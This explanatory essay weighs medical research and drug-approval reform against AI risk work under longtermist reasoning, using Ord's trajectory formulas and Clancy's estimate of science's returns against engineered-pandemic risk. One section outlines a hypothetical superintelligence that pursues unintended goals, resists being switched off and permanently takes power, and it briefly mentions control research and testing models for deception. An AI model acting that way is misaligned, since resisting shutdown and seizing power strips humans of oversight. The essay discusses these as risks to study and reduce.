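# Medical research and drug-approval reform or AI risk work: which do longtermist priorities favour?

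## What longtermism asks of medicine and of AI risk work

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A donor who shares this priority can fund medical research or AI risk work, which includes technical research, testing and policy meant to lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. A graduate with a talent for science can train for either. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) give the choice between a career in AI safety and one in medicine as an example of the decisions to which longtermism applies most clearly.

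Some donors fund both medical research and AI risk work, and must decide how to split their money between them. The OpenAI Foundation, the AI company's non-profit arm, has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. In March 2026, Taylor, the foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to spend at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes.

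### The argument for longtermism

The best-known statement of the argument for longtermism is *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021). It describes longtermism as the view that we should take particular care that the far future goes well, where the far future is everything after some distant date, such as a hundred years from now. Strong longtermism is the bolder claim that nothing about what we do now matters more than its effect on the far future. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) distinguishes weak longtermists, who count the long-term future among the key moral priorities, from strong longtermists, who consider it the key priority.

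Greaves and MacAskill limit the strong thesis to the most important decisions people now face, which they take to be how to spend money that could go to any cause and which career to choose. They hold that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They judge options on the evidence available at the time, mostly by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability.

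The argument has three steps, and the first is to estimate the number of future lives. Mammal species typically last between half a million and six million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for humans for about a billion. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) make a deliberately cautious estimate, which assumes a 0.1% chance that humanity survives that billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. Ten million centuries would hold 10¹⁷ lives, and 0.1% of that is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, which is more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today. Settlement of other planets, or conscious computer programs, would make the figure far larger. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, and they offer 10¹⁴ for readers who give no weight to either possibility.

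The next step is the moral claim that all consequences count equally, whenever they happen. Economists discount future money, partly because they expect people to be richer later, when an extra pound will do less for them. Greaves and colleagues see no such reason to discount suffering or joy. If you could save one person from torture ten years from now, or two people a hundred years from now, they think the right choice is clearly to save the two. Even at a discount of only 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, so the size of the future would hardly matter.

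The last of the three steps is the empirical claim that some things we can do now will predictably make the far future better, and it is the hardest to establish.

### Why most good effects fade

The usual worry about longtermism is that the expected difference between two acts shrinks with time, perhaps so fast that the near-term effects outweigh all the later ones. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis, and their 2019 draft, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, describes it as the most serious objection to their view.

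Suppose a company brings a heart drug to market three years early. Patients who would have died in those three years live longer, which is a large gain. But the world would have had the drug three years later anyway. After a century, all of those patients are dead, and nobody can say whether the later effects of their extra years did more good than harm.

Saving a life changes who meets whom and which children are born, and these differences multiply over the centuries. As they do, we become less able to tell whether they help or harm. Greaves and MacAskill accept that in everyday decisions such unforeseeable effects cancel out in expected value, because they are as likely to be good as bad.

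Greaves and colleagues think the effects of some acts do not fade over time. They compare the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind keeps the ball moving, so a small push soon makes no difference to where it lies, but if the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. The hole represents a persistent state, a condition the world tends to remain in for a very long time once it enters. If some persistent states are better than others, and we can change the odds of ending up in one rather than another, the benefit lasts as long as the state does. Human extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again.

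The expected value of reducing extinction risk is the fall in the risk multiplied by the number of future lives at stake. With 10¹⁴ lives to come, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

Greaves and MacAskill test this on asteroids, where the costs are fairly well known. Their benchmark for near-term good is bednets against malaria, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids near the Earth, had cost $71 million by 2012. On their assumptions about how dangerous a large impact would be and how well people could prepare for one, each $100 spent on the survey saved the equivalent of 0.05 lives if the future holds 10¹⁴ people, twice what bednets achieve, and 500 lives if it holds 10¹⁸. Finding the remaining large asteroids would save fewer lives per $100, 0.00003 on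 the smaller estimate of the future and 0.3 on the larger. So even for an unusually measurable risk, whether the work beats bednets can depend on how many future people one expects.

### Existential risk and whose lives count

An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Schmidt and Barrett's examples of the second kind include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an advanced AI that permanently takes power away from humans. The definition has no sharp boundary. Greaves and Tarsney note that, on a broad reading, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe by living happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years and never settling space, because it would have achieved only a tiny part of what it could have.

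How bad extinction would be depends on whether we should count the lives of people whose existence depends on our choice, a moral question that evidence about asteroids or AI can't settle. On an impersonal view, we should count them. If those lives would be good, their absence is a loss, and extinction is far worse than the deaths alone. On a person-affecting view, we should count only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Greaves and colleagues describe this view as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives". Extinction would then be terrible for the roughly eight billion people it killed, but later generations would lose nothing by never existing. Even on the cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, more than 10,000 times as many lives are at stake on the impersonal view as on the person-affecting view.

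Large decisions change who is born, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would not have existed had we chosen differently. Strict ("narrow") person-affecting views therefore leave out almost all of the far future. "Wide" versions avoid this by pairing the people in one future with an equal number in the other and comparing how well they fare, even though they are different individuals. Greaves and MacAskill use the wide versions to argue that the case for AI risk work does not depend on an impersonal view. An AI that seized power might fill the galaxy with other AIs, and a dictator who controlled AI might want a great many subjects. In such cases the future has a large population whether or not we prevent the takeover, and our choices affect how well its inhabitants live. Where the inhabitants are AIs, the argument also requires that their welfare counts morally.

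People alive today matter under both outlooks. A treatment that helps living patients is good, and so is preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill those patients.

### How a medicine is made, and how it could matter later

Drug development usually starts with a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Researchers find or design a compound that acts on it, then test the compound in cells and animals to see whether it is toxic and how the body absorbs and clears it. In the United States, the developer next files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can block any trial in people that it judges unsafe. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment,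 often in thousands of patients. The pivotal trials, on which a regulator mainly bases its judgment that a medicine works, are usually Phase 3 trials. The developer then submits the results, with details of how it will manufacture the drug, and the FDA decides whether to allow its sale. According to Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials.

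A donor can fund research to change which compounds enter this process, or fund drug-approval reform to change the rules and practices regulators use to test and admit new medicines. The aim of reform is to make medicines available sooner or more cheaply.

The comparison with bednets does not settle the long-run value of any of this work, because Greaves and MacAskill count only the nets' near-term benefits. They doubt that handing out nets is also the best way to improve the far future, since it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best thing for this century were also the best for all later ones, but they do not rule it out. Greaves and Tarsney add that the standard argument supports only what they call minimal longtermism, the claim that it is extremely important to put more resources into reducing risks from dangerous technologies. The argument leaves open how many other activities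 also improve the far future. Medicine might do so in four ways.

A cure that comes sooner may also bring later advances sooner, because researchers build on earlier discoveries and people who stay healthy go on working. If all later development happened earlier, every later generation would benefit, by an amount that depends on where progress eventually leads.

Medicine can also raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Better health systems catch outbreaks early, and vaccines can stop them. But knowledge of how to alter a virus also helps people who want to make a more dangerous one. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba makes the same point about AI tools for biology, which could speed up the search for cures and also make harmful pathogens easier to design.

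Longer and healthier lives may change how people and institutions behave. Someone who expects to be alive in a hundred years has a selfish reason to care what the world will be like then. But Schmidt and Barrett report the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that life extension, together with AI surveillance, could let dictators hold on to power for a very long time. These effects are the most speculative of the four, and even their direction is uncertain.

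Finally, medical work can help people solve later problems, including unforeseen ones. It trains scientists and leaves behind laboratories, trial networks and data. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, later supplied the data for AlphaFold2, an AI system that transformed the prediction of protein shapes. Mahajan and Trefethen describe a similar hope for CTD Commons, a project to publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, including animal toxicology and correspondence with the FDA, so that other teams can learn from them.

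Greaves and Tarsney raise a difficulty for all four. Goals with large near-term benefits already attract governments and charities, so one more donor may struggle to achieve much. They make an exception for the many health systems in poor countries that are still badly underfunded.

### How AI risk work could matter

The main case for AI risk work is more direct because this work could lower the probability of an existential catastrophe. The concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways superintelligence could go wrong. In one, a superintelligent system pursues goals its makers did not intend, gathers resources, resists being switched off, and kills humanity or permanently shuts it out of power. In the other, the system does what it is told, but an authoritarian government gets it first and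 uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers would make rebellion hopeless, and the ruler could hand power to an AI successor with the same aims.

Either outcome could be a persistent state. Software does not age, and copies of it can outlast any machine, so a regime that runs on it need not end as human regimes do. Preventing such a takeover could therefore have lasting effects, provided no later disaster destroys humanity anyway. It is much harder to establish how far a given project lowers the danger, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

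AI risk work takes several forms. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and control researchers look for ways to use a system safely even if it has other aims. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and for deception, ideally independently of the companies that built them. Policy specialists work on safety standards, on laws, and on agreements that would keep companies or countries from racing one another. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, writes that the company's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see this as one part of the task. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme is broader than AI risk work in the sense used here, because it also covers the effects of chatbots on children.

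The field has grown quickly. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation focused on these problems, Open Philanthropy, which spent less than $30 million a year on them. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. This growth matters because Greaves and MacAskill call neglect of the problem crucial to their case, and because in most fields the best opportunities are taken first. It may matter differently to donors and researchers, because Coefficient Giving reports that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them.

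## Bringing all progress forward by a year, compared with lowering extinction risk

The simplest long-run case for medical research is that an early cure also brings later advances forward. We can gauge how much this could be worth by imagining that science, technology, the economy and social norms all move a year ahead and stay there, a far larger effect than any single cure could have.

Greaves and MacAskill imagine the world reaching in 2029 the level of progress it would otherwise have reached in 2030, then carrying on as before. As long as conditions keep improving, people at every later date are a little better off. Over millions of years, these small benefits could add up to something enormous, depending on how the future goes and how it ends.

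### The future as a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord treats humanity's future as a curve. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve at any date is the value of human life per year at that date. The curve stops when humanity's future ends. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its length.

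On a utilitarian view, the height of the curve is all the happiness in the world minus all the suffering. On other views, it could also include knowledge, art or the state of the environment. A convenient unit is the year of present world welfare, which is the value of the world's population living for one year as well as it does now, so the curve's height today is 1.

The method requires that value can be added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. Many moral theories meet both conditions, including the view that we should maximise total welfare and some person-affecting views. A theory that ranks histories by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives does not, because it makes the value of a life today depend on how many people live at other times. The curve also leaves out rights and duties that don't depend on how much good an act produces. Ord does not discount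 later welfare.

### What a year gained is worth

Ord calls a change an advancement if it makes humanity reach every later stage of its development earlier by a fixed time. Suppose, to begin with, that progress has no effect on when humanity ends, because the cause will be an asteroid or the ageing sun. Economists call an end time of this kind exogenous. To value a one-year advancement, Ord cuts the curve into three pieces:

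- A is the coming year, at roughly the present level of welfare.
- B is everything after that, up to the end time.
- C is the year that would have come next if humanity had not ended when it did.

Without the advancement, humanity lives through A and then B. With it, humanity skips A, starts on B at once, finishes B a year early and has time for C before the end. B occurs either way, so the improvement is C minus A. This gives a short formula:

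Value of an advancement ≈ (final value per year − present value per year) × time gained

Suppose that life will eventually be ten times as good per year as it is now, because people live better or there are more of them, and that the future lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. Bringing progress forward by a year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 10, so it is worth 9 years of present world welfare. That is a very large benefit, about nine years of life at today's standard for each of eight billion people.

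The value of the advancement would be no larger if the future lasted a billion years. The advancement leaves people better off at every date until the end, but each year's benefit is only the difference between that year's level of welfare and the next year's. These differences add up to the last level minus the first, whether humanity takes a thousand years or a billion to get there. A longer future makes B longer and leaves A and C unchanged. It raises the value of an advancement only if it also lets humanity reach a higher final level.

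The formula is approximate because it treats A and C as years of constant value. Ord calculates that if welfare changes by less than 5% a year, the estimates of A and C are right to within 5% for advancements of up to a year. He also thinks gaining a whole year would be very hard, since it might take about a year's effort from everyone alive. Even an unusually effective project might gain only days. In the example, each day gained is worth nine days of present world welfare.

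### When progress brings the end nearer

Progress could itself lead to extinction. In a separate essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord imagines a technology that is more destructive than nuclear weapons and easier to obtain, and that leads to extinction soon after its discovery. If all progress comes a year sooner, so does the discovery. The end time is then endogenous, meaning that faster progress brings it nearer.

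Humanity then skips A, lives through B a year earlier and never reaches C. It loses a year at the present level and gains nothing, so the advancement is worth minus 1 year of present world welfare. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point in a footnote, saying that the world loses the value of one year if faster progress brings extinction forward equally.

Ord's examples of exogenous ends are the death of the sun, a supervolcano and an asteroid. His endogenous ones are nuclear war, running out of resources too soon, and a civilisation that slowly decays under its own bureaucracy. He does not say which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He objects that historians and economists have documented how much progress has improved people's lives without asking whether it also shortens humanity's future.

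How much this matters depends on how good the future would be. In the example, an advancement gains 9 years of present world welfare if the end time is exogenous and loses 1 if it is endogenous. Its expected value is therefore positive if the chance of an exogenous end is above 10%, and at even odds it is 4 years. If later life were only one and a half times as good as life now, the chance would have to be above two thirds.

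Ord adds a caveat that could reverse the result for an endogenous end. The simple calculation compares two definite histories, but each year carries some chance of catastrophe, and an advancement might avoid a year of that risk. This applies to risk that builds up for as long as humanity is vulnerable, for example while it cannot deflect a large asteroid, because reaching the defence a year sooner means one year less of exposure. An advancement does not reduce the risk from a particular step, such as building the first superintelligence, because faster progress only makes that step come sooner.

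The extinction risk avoided by skipping a year can easily outweigh the other effects. The whole future in the example is worth 10 million years of present world welfare, so avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is worth 10 such years, ten times the value lost with the missing year. But Ord points out that there is little natural extinction risk for progress to remove, while progress seems to be adding larger risks.

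### The break-even risk reduction

To compare the one-year advancement with work to prevent extinction using the same numbers, Ord simplifies existential risk to a single gamble that humanity faces now. The rest of the future is worth the full 10 million if humanity avoids the catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't. The break-even risk reduction, which is the fall in existential risk worth as much as the one-year advancement, is 9 divided by 10 million, or about one in a million.

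Strictly, this is a proportional increase in the chance of survival. In Ord's example, the risk is 20%, and cutting it by one percentage point raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which makes the expected value of the future 1.25% larger. Bringing progress forward also has value only if humanity survives, so the starting level of risk reduces the value of both options equally and does not change which is better.

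How good later life is hardly affects the break-even reduction in extinction risk. If later life were a thousand times as good as now, the advancement would be worth 999 and the future a billion, so the break-even would still be about one in a million. The length of the future has a much greater effect. If it lasts a billion years, the break-even falls to about one in a billion.

Ord thinks improving the chance of survival by one in a million is much more achievable than advancing all progress by a year. His estimate of the effort involved makes this plausible. If advancing progress by a year takes a year's work from everyone alive, the same work directed at survival would need to cut the risk by only one part in a million to do as much good. The formula can't establish which is more achievable, though, and we need separate evidence on how much spending reduces AI risk.

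The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity could one day settle the galaxies around our own, every delay means lives that nobody gets to live. Counting only biological humans, Bostrom estimated the loss at about 10¹⁴ potential lives for each second of delay. He nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might delay settlement by years or decades. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers have often used his phrase for the loss from extinction, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

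On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, bringing all progress forward by a year could be enormously valuable and still be worth less than a small cut in extinction risk. They imagine that at the end of civilisation 10¹⁷ people live across the Milky Way, with lives ten times as good as ours. One extra year in that state would contain more than 100,000 times as much value as the whole lives of everyone alive today. But if the settlements last a billion years, as in their estimate of future population, that year is a billionth of the total, and a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk would be worth about the same.

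These conclusions depend on both the arithmetic and an impersonal view, which also counts people who don't yet exist. Bostrom accepted that speed matters much more if only existing people count, because a technology benefits them only if it arrives in their lifetime.

### Changes that would be worth more than an advancement

Some changes to the curve do grow in value with the length of the future. Ord describes three, besides reducing existential risk.

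A speed-up makes progress permanently faster. With a 1% speed-up, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so it gets further and further ahead of where it would have been. If humanity ends at a date that doesn't depend on its progress (an exogenous end time), a speed-up is good when the value per year at the end is above the average for the whole future. If the end comes at a particular stage of progress (an endogenous end time), humanity passes through the same stages but spends less time in each, and loses roughly 1% of the future's total value.

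A gain raises the value of every future year by a fixed amount. Saving a species from extinction might be a gain, if its existence has value in itself. An enhancement raises the value of every future year by a fixed proportion. A permanent improvement in everyone's health might do this.

The table applies these formulas to the example. For the speed-ups, it assumes that life improves steadily for 1,000 years and then stays at ten times its present level. Leaving this climb out of the other rows makes little difference over a million years.

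| Change | How to calculate its value | Value in years of present world welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, exogenous end time | (final − present value per year) × time gained | 9 |
| One-year advancement, endogenous end time | −(present value per year) × time gained | −1 |
| 1% speed-up, exogenous end time | (final − average value per year) × about 1% of the future's length | about 45 |
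| 1% speed-up, endogenous end time | about −1% of the whole future | about −99,000 |
| Gain equal to 1% of present welfare | yearly gain × length of the future | 10,000 |
| 1% enhancement | 1% of the whole future | 100,000 |
| One-in-a-million rise in the chance of survival | one millionth of the whole future | 10 |

Medical research offers many apparent speed-ups, such as better ways of running clinical trials, which make all later trials faster, and apparent enhancements, such as cures, which improve health for every later generation. But someone else would probably have found them later. If a new trial method makes progress 1% faster, and other researchers would have adopted it ten years later anyway, its inventors have gained humanity about a tenth of a year, or five weeks. The method is a small advancement rather than a speed-up, because after those ten years progress runs at the same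 speed as it would have without them.

Ord thinks this is probably true of agriculture, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. He is less sure about the industrial revolution, because scholars disagree about whether it would have happened later if it had not started when it did. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a true speed-up, since people seem to have invented it only once.

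Most apparent gains and enhancements fail the same test. A cure that made everyone 1% better off for the rest of history would be worth 100,000 years of present world welfare, but only if nobody would ever have found it otherwise. Ord expects real enhancements to be more likely where something is about to become permanent, such as the values that guide a civilisation. Preventing extinction passes the test more easily, because nobody can reverse extinction.

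### Reaching a plateau sooner

*Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* (Tristan D, 2024) summarised an article by Lundgren and Kudlek, who doubt that anyone can predict how medical research will affect the distant future. A commenter, JackM, replied that investing in research now brings progress forward, so if medicine eventually reaches a plateau, we would get there earlier and have more time to enjoy the best medicine possible.

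This is correct if the end time is exogenous, and Ord's formula gives the value of the gain. A one-year advancement then gives humanity exactly one more year on the plateau, however long the plateau lasts. The formula already includes that extra year as piece C. If the end time is endogenous, humanity both reaches and leaves the plateau a year sooner, so it gains no time there.

Medicine is also only one part of progress. Suppose better medicine accounts for 3 of the 9 units by which later life is better than life now. Bringing medicine alone forward by a year would then be worth 3 years of present world welfare, and lowering existential risk by about one in three million would be worth the same. Ord warns that when only some fields move ahead, the others may hold them back, so medicine may not stay a full year ahead.

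Ord's formula for a temporary lead multiplies the time gained by the difference between the value per year when progress returns to its old schedule and the value per year now. If all progress comes a year early but the lead disappears when life is twice as good as today, the advancement is worth 1 year of present world welfare instead of 9. By the same formula, a heart drug that arrives three years early and speeds up nothing else is worth almost nothing beyond its near-term benefits.

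Greaves and Tarsney give reasons to expect the benefits of growth to plateau. Beyond a certain point, more wealth seems to do little for people's welfare, and the Earth can support only so many people at once. They are responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that faster growth could leave people better off at every future time, perhaps for millions of years. On their view, growth follows an S-shaped curve, and speeding it up brings the plateau slightly sooner without raising it. Medicine has a similar limit, because once a disease harms nobody, research on it can't prevent any more suffering.

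In the discussion, Tristan D objected that medical research could have much larger effects than such a calculation allows, or harmful effects, or almost none. That is a good reason not to treat 3 or 9 as a forecast, but it does not show that medicine does better than the formula suggests, since the unknown effects might as easily be bad as good.

### A future that keeps improving

An advancement is worth far more if life keeps improving until the end. Suppose value per year grows by 2% a year until then. Moving ahead by one year makes every later moment 2% better, so the advancement is worth 2% of the value of the entire future. To match it, AI risk work would have to raise the chance of survival by 2%, which is 20,000 times the break-even in the example.

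Growth like this can't continue for long on the scale of the human future. After 10,000 years at 2%, each year would be worth about 10⁸⁶ times as much as a year now, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ord also notes that exponential economic growth does not show that value has grown exponentially. In *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025), which was set up for contributors to *Essays on Longtermism* to introduce their chapters, Ord wrote that advancements are competitive if value rises exponentially until the end, but that he thinks this unlikely over the very long run.

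Slower kinds of growth change the answer only a little. If humanity spreads through space in every direction and each new place adds its own stream of value, value per year might grow with the cube of time. The final year would be worth four times the average year, so a one-year advancement in a million-year future would be worth about four millionths of the total, instead of one millionth. Linear growth from a low starting point gives about two millionths. For an advancement to be worth much more, value in the final year must be far above the average, or the lead must last until a very high and narrow peak in value and then disappear.

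### A frontier that recedes

Space settlement is another reason for haste, because the universe is expanding and each year more distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. Greaves and Tarsney point out that settling space earlier could therefore raise the level at which civilisation eventually plateaus, as well as bringing that plateau forward. They call this perhaps the strongest longtermist argument for faster economic growth. The argument also applies to medical research if that research helps the economy grow.

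But the benefit is small compared with everything that remains in reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that about one part in five billion of this is lost each year. Light that left Earth now could eventually reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that distance shrinks by roughly one light year a year. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the volume within reach shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion a year, which is close to Ord's figure. A year's delay in setting out would therefore be about as bad as a one-in-five-billion increase in existential risk. This supports Bostrom's claim that whether humanity ever settles space matters more than how soon, a claim Greaves and Tarsney say he made with only minimal argument.

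### Progress in some fields and not others

Real projects never move everything forward evenly. Ord thinks work to advance progress can be worth more in the long run than work to reduce existential risk only if it has more complicated effects on the future. For example, it might bring defensive technologies forward faster than dangerous ones, or help societies make wiser decisions. Because such effects change humanity's chance of surviving, their value grows with the length of the future.

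Ord's essay argues that if advancing everything would be bad on balance, but advancing some fields would be good, then advancing the remaining fields must be worse than advancing everything. This is awkward for supporters of progress in general, who might then have reason to delay those fields.

Even a very small side effect on risk can determine whether a medical programme is good for the long-run future. Suppose a programme brought all progress forward by a year and also lowered existential risk by one in a million. In the example, the lower risk would be worth 10 years of present world welfare, and the year gained would be worth 9. If the programme instead raised the risk by one in a million, the loss of 10 years would outweigh the gain of 9.

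## One extra year of science, with the risk of engineered pandemics counted

Medical progress could raise the risk of extinction by helping people make deadlier viruses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy weighed this danger against the benefits of science. Clancy ran a programme at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that made grants to speed up science. Some of his colleagues feared that such grants might do more harm than good.

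Clancy's estimate covers all of science, which he defines as research into how the world works, excluding product development. The world spends about $357 billion a year on such research.

### What a year without science would cost

Clancy borrowed his method from the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who imagined stopping all research and development for one year. A country that did this would save a year's research budget but later lose a year of technological improvement. In the United States, income per person grows by about 2% a year, so people would miss roughly one year of that growth. Growth would then resume, but incomes would stay about 2% lower than they would otherwise have been.

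Clancy imagines a one-year pause in science alone, and also counts the effects on health and on the danger from new technology. The value of the year's science is the difference between a world with it and a world without it.

For income, he attributes half of American growth, or 1% a year, to technology. The other half came from changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling. He assumes that a one-year pause in science would eventually reduce one year's technological growth by a quarter, so incomes would grow by 0.75% instead of 1% in that year and stay about 0.25% lower than they would otherwise have been. He chose a quarter by judgement, based on several kinds of evidence. In a 1994 survey, corporate research managers said that about 20% of their projects depended on public research. In 2018, 26% of American patents cited a scientific paper, and many more were linked to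 one indirectly through other patents. But inventors could use existing knowledge for a year, so a pause would slow their work without stopping it.

Clancy attributes half of the rise in life expectancy to science and the rest to economic growth. Because science also contributes to growth, its total share is 56%. A pause in science would therefore lose about seven months of one year's progress in survival. There is less evidence for health than for income, but Clancy would be surprised if the true effects were more than double or less than half his figures.

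These losses would come late, because in Clancy's model the benefits of this year's science begin after 74 years. A discovery takes about 20 years to become a usable technology in a leading economy, and Clancy estimates that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. He bases that estimate on how far average world income and life expectancy lag behind those of the leading countries.

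### Discounting for unpredictability

Clancy discounts these benefits by 2% a year. He agrees with Greaves and colleagues that future lives matter as much as present ones, but he discounts because the effects of our actions are harder to predict the further ahead we look. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. Of this, 1.6 percentage points are for AI transforming society, 0.3 for some other major break in economic history, and 0.08 for extinction from causes other than AI.

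At this rate, benefits that arrive in 74 years count for 22% of their full value. Clancy assumes that the extra year of science makes no expected difference once past trends stop holding, so the calculation leaves out everything after that point.

In a podcast interview with Clancy, 80,000 Hours questioned whether the world changes so completely every 50 years or so. Clancy replied that it has not in the past, but that he expects the coming decades to be stranger. A lower discount rate would give more weight to the distant benefits of science and would generally make a pause look worse.

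### The danger from engineered viruses

Clancy weighs the benefits of science against the dangers of what he calls the time of perils. The phrase usually means a limited period of unusually high existential risk, but he uses it only for biological danger. He assumes that from about 2038, new discoveries will allow small groups or even individuals to make viruses deadlier than any in nature. Such work has so far required years of training and help from other specialists, but AI could lower that barrier.

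An extra year of science makes this period start a year earlier. A new virus can cross borders in weeks, while a useful technology takes decades to spread, so most people would face the danger long before they received the benefits.

Clancy leaves AI risk out of the model on the grounds that companies drive progress in AI, mostly outside the academic institutions whose work he is valuing. His results therefore bear on whether faster science is good for the long-run future at all, but they cannot show whether a donor should prefer medical research to AI risk work.

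### What forecasters expected

To estimate the biological danger, Clancy used a forecasting tournament about existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions, and the others were experts on particular dangers, only 14 of them on biosecurity.

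Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then debated with the other group. They could revise their forecasts after each stage. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on nearer-term questions and for predicting other participants' answers.

The two groups still disagreed after months of argument. The table gives their median forecasts and the yearly risks Clancy derived from them. He had to assume how many people a typical pandemic of each size would kill, and he adjusted for the chance that AI or some other catastrophe changes the world first.

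| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered pandemic kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Chance that an engineered pandemic causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Added yearly risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of extinction in the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

Covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021. The superforecasters' figures therefore amount to one extra year like 2021 every 48 years, and the experts' figures to one every two and a half years. The two groups' extinction estimates differ by a factor of more than 140. The evidence for these estimates is also the weakest, because the organisers asked about extinction from engineered viruses only after the tournament, and participants had not debated the question as thoroughly.

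### The return on a dollar of science

Clancy finds that an average dollar spent on science would produce about $69 of benefit if there were no biological danger. A dollar of benefit is the welfare that someone earning $50,000 a year would gain from one more dollar. Higher incomes account for $39 and better health for $25. The remaining $5 comes from the two together, because people live their extra years in a richer world.

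Counting this danger reduces the return to $68 using the superforecasters' forecasts and to about $48 using the experts'. For the return to fall to zero, the time of perils would have to add about 0.13% to everyone's yearly risk of death, which would be worse than living through 2021 every year. That increase is more than three times the experts' figure and about 60 times the superforecasters'.

A simpler calculation shows why the break-even is about this size. Clancy imagines a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. If science continues, the child spends one extra year in danger, with an added chance *d* of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The extra year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.13% better through higher income and 0.26% better through longer survival. The parent should prefer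 science to continue if 2*d* is less than 0.39%, or *d* is below about 0.2%. The full model adds many complications and gives a similar figure.

The size of the return depends partly on a moral view. In an earlier version of the model, Clancy let science permanently raise the population growth rate and counted the additional people's welfare in full, and a dollar spent on science returned $331. In the version that gives $69, the same number of people are born either way, so the health benefits come only from preventing early deaths, and medical progress slows as people approach a maximum age of 120. Clancy prefers this version because it fits population projections better. Both versions favour science on either group's forecasts, as long as extinction is counted only as the deaths it causes.

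An extra year of science looks worse in the model if only people alive today are counted. Most of them will still be alive when the danger begins in about 15 years but will have died before the benefits begin in 74. Excluding future people therefore removes most of the benefit and much less of the harm. The model exaggerates this effect by using a single average lag, because patients in rich countries receive new medicines much sooner than the global average.

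### What later forecasts add

Clancy gives the superforecasters a three-in-four chance of being closer to the truth. The tournament participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to think catastrophe less likely, which may mean they understood the arguments better. Participants who worried about one danger also tended to worry about unrelated ones. For example, those most concerned about AI gave a much higher chance of disaster from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, while superforecasters get regular feedback that would correct excessive optimism. He also cites two small studies of past forecasts but gives them little weight.

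Newer results weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the example of MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. Experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result that AI models achieved, and superforecasters had given it 9.3%. If AI makes it easier to engineer a virus, people who expected slow progress in AI may also have underestimated the biological risk.

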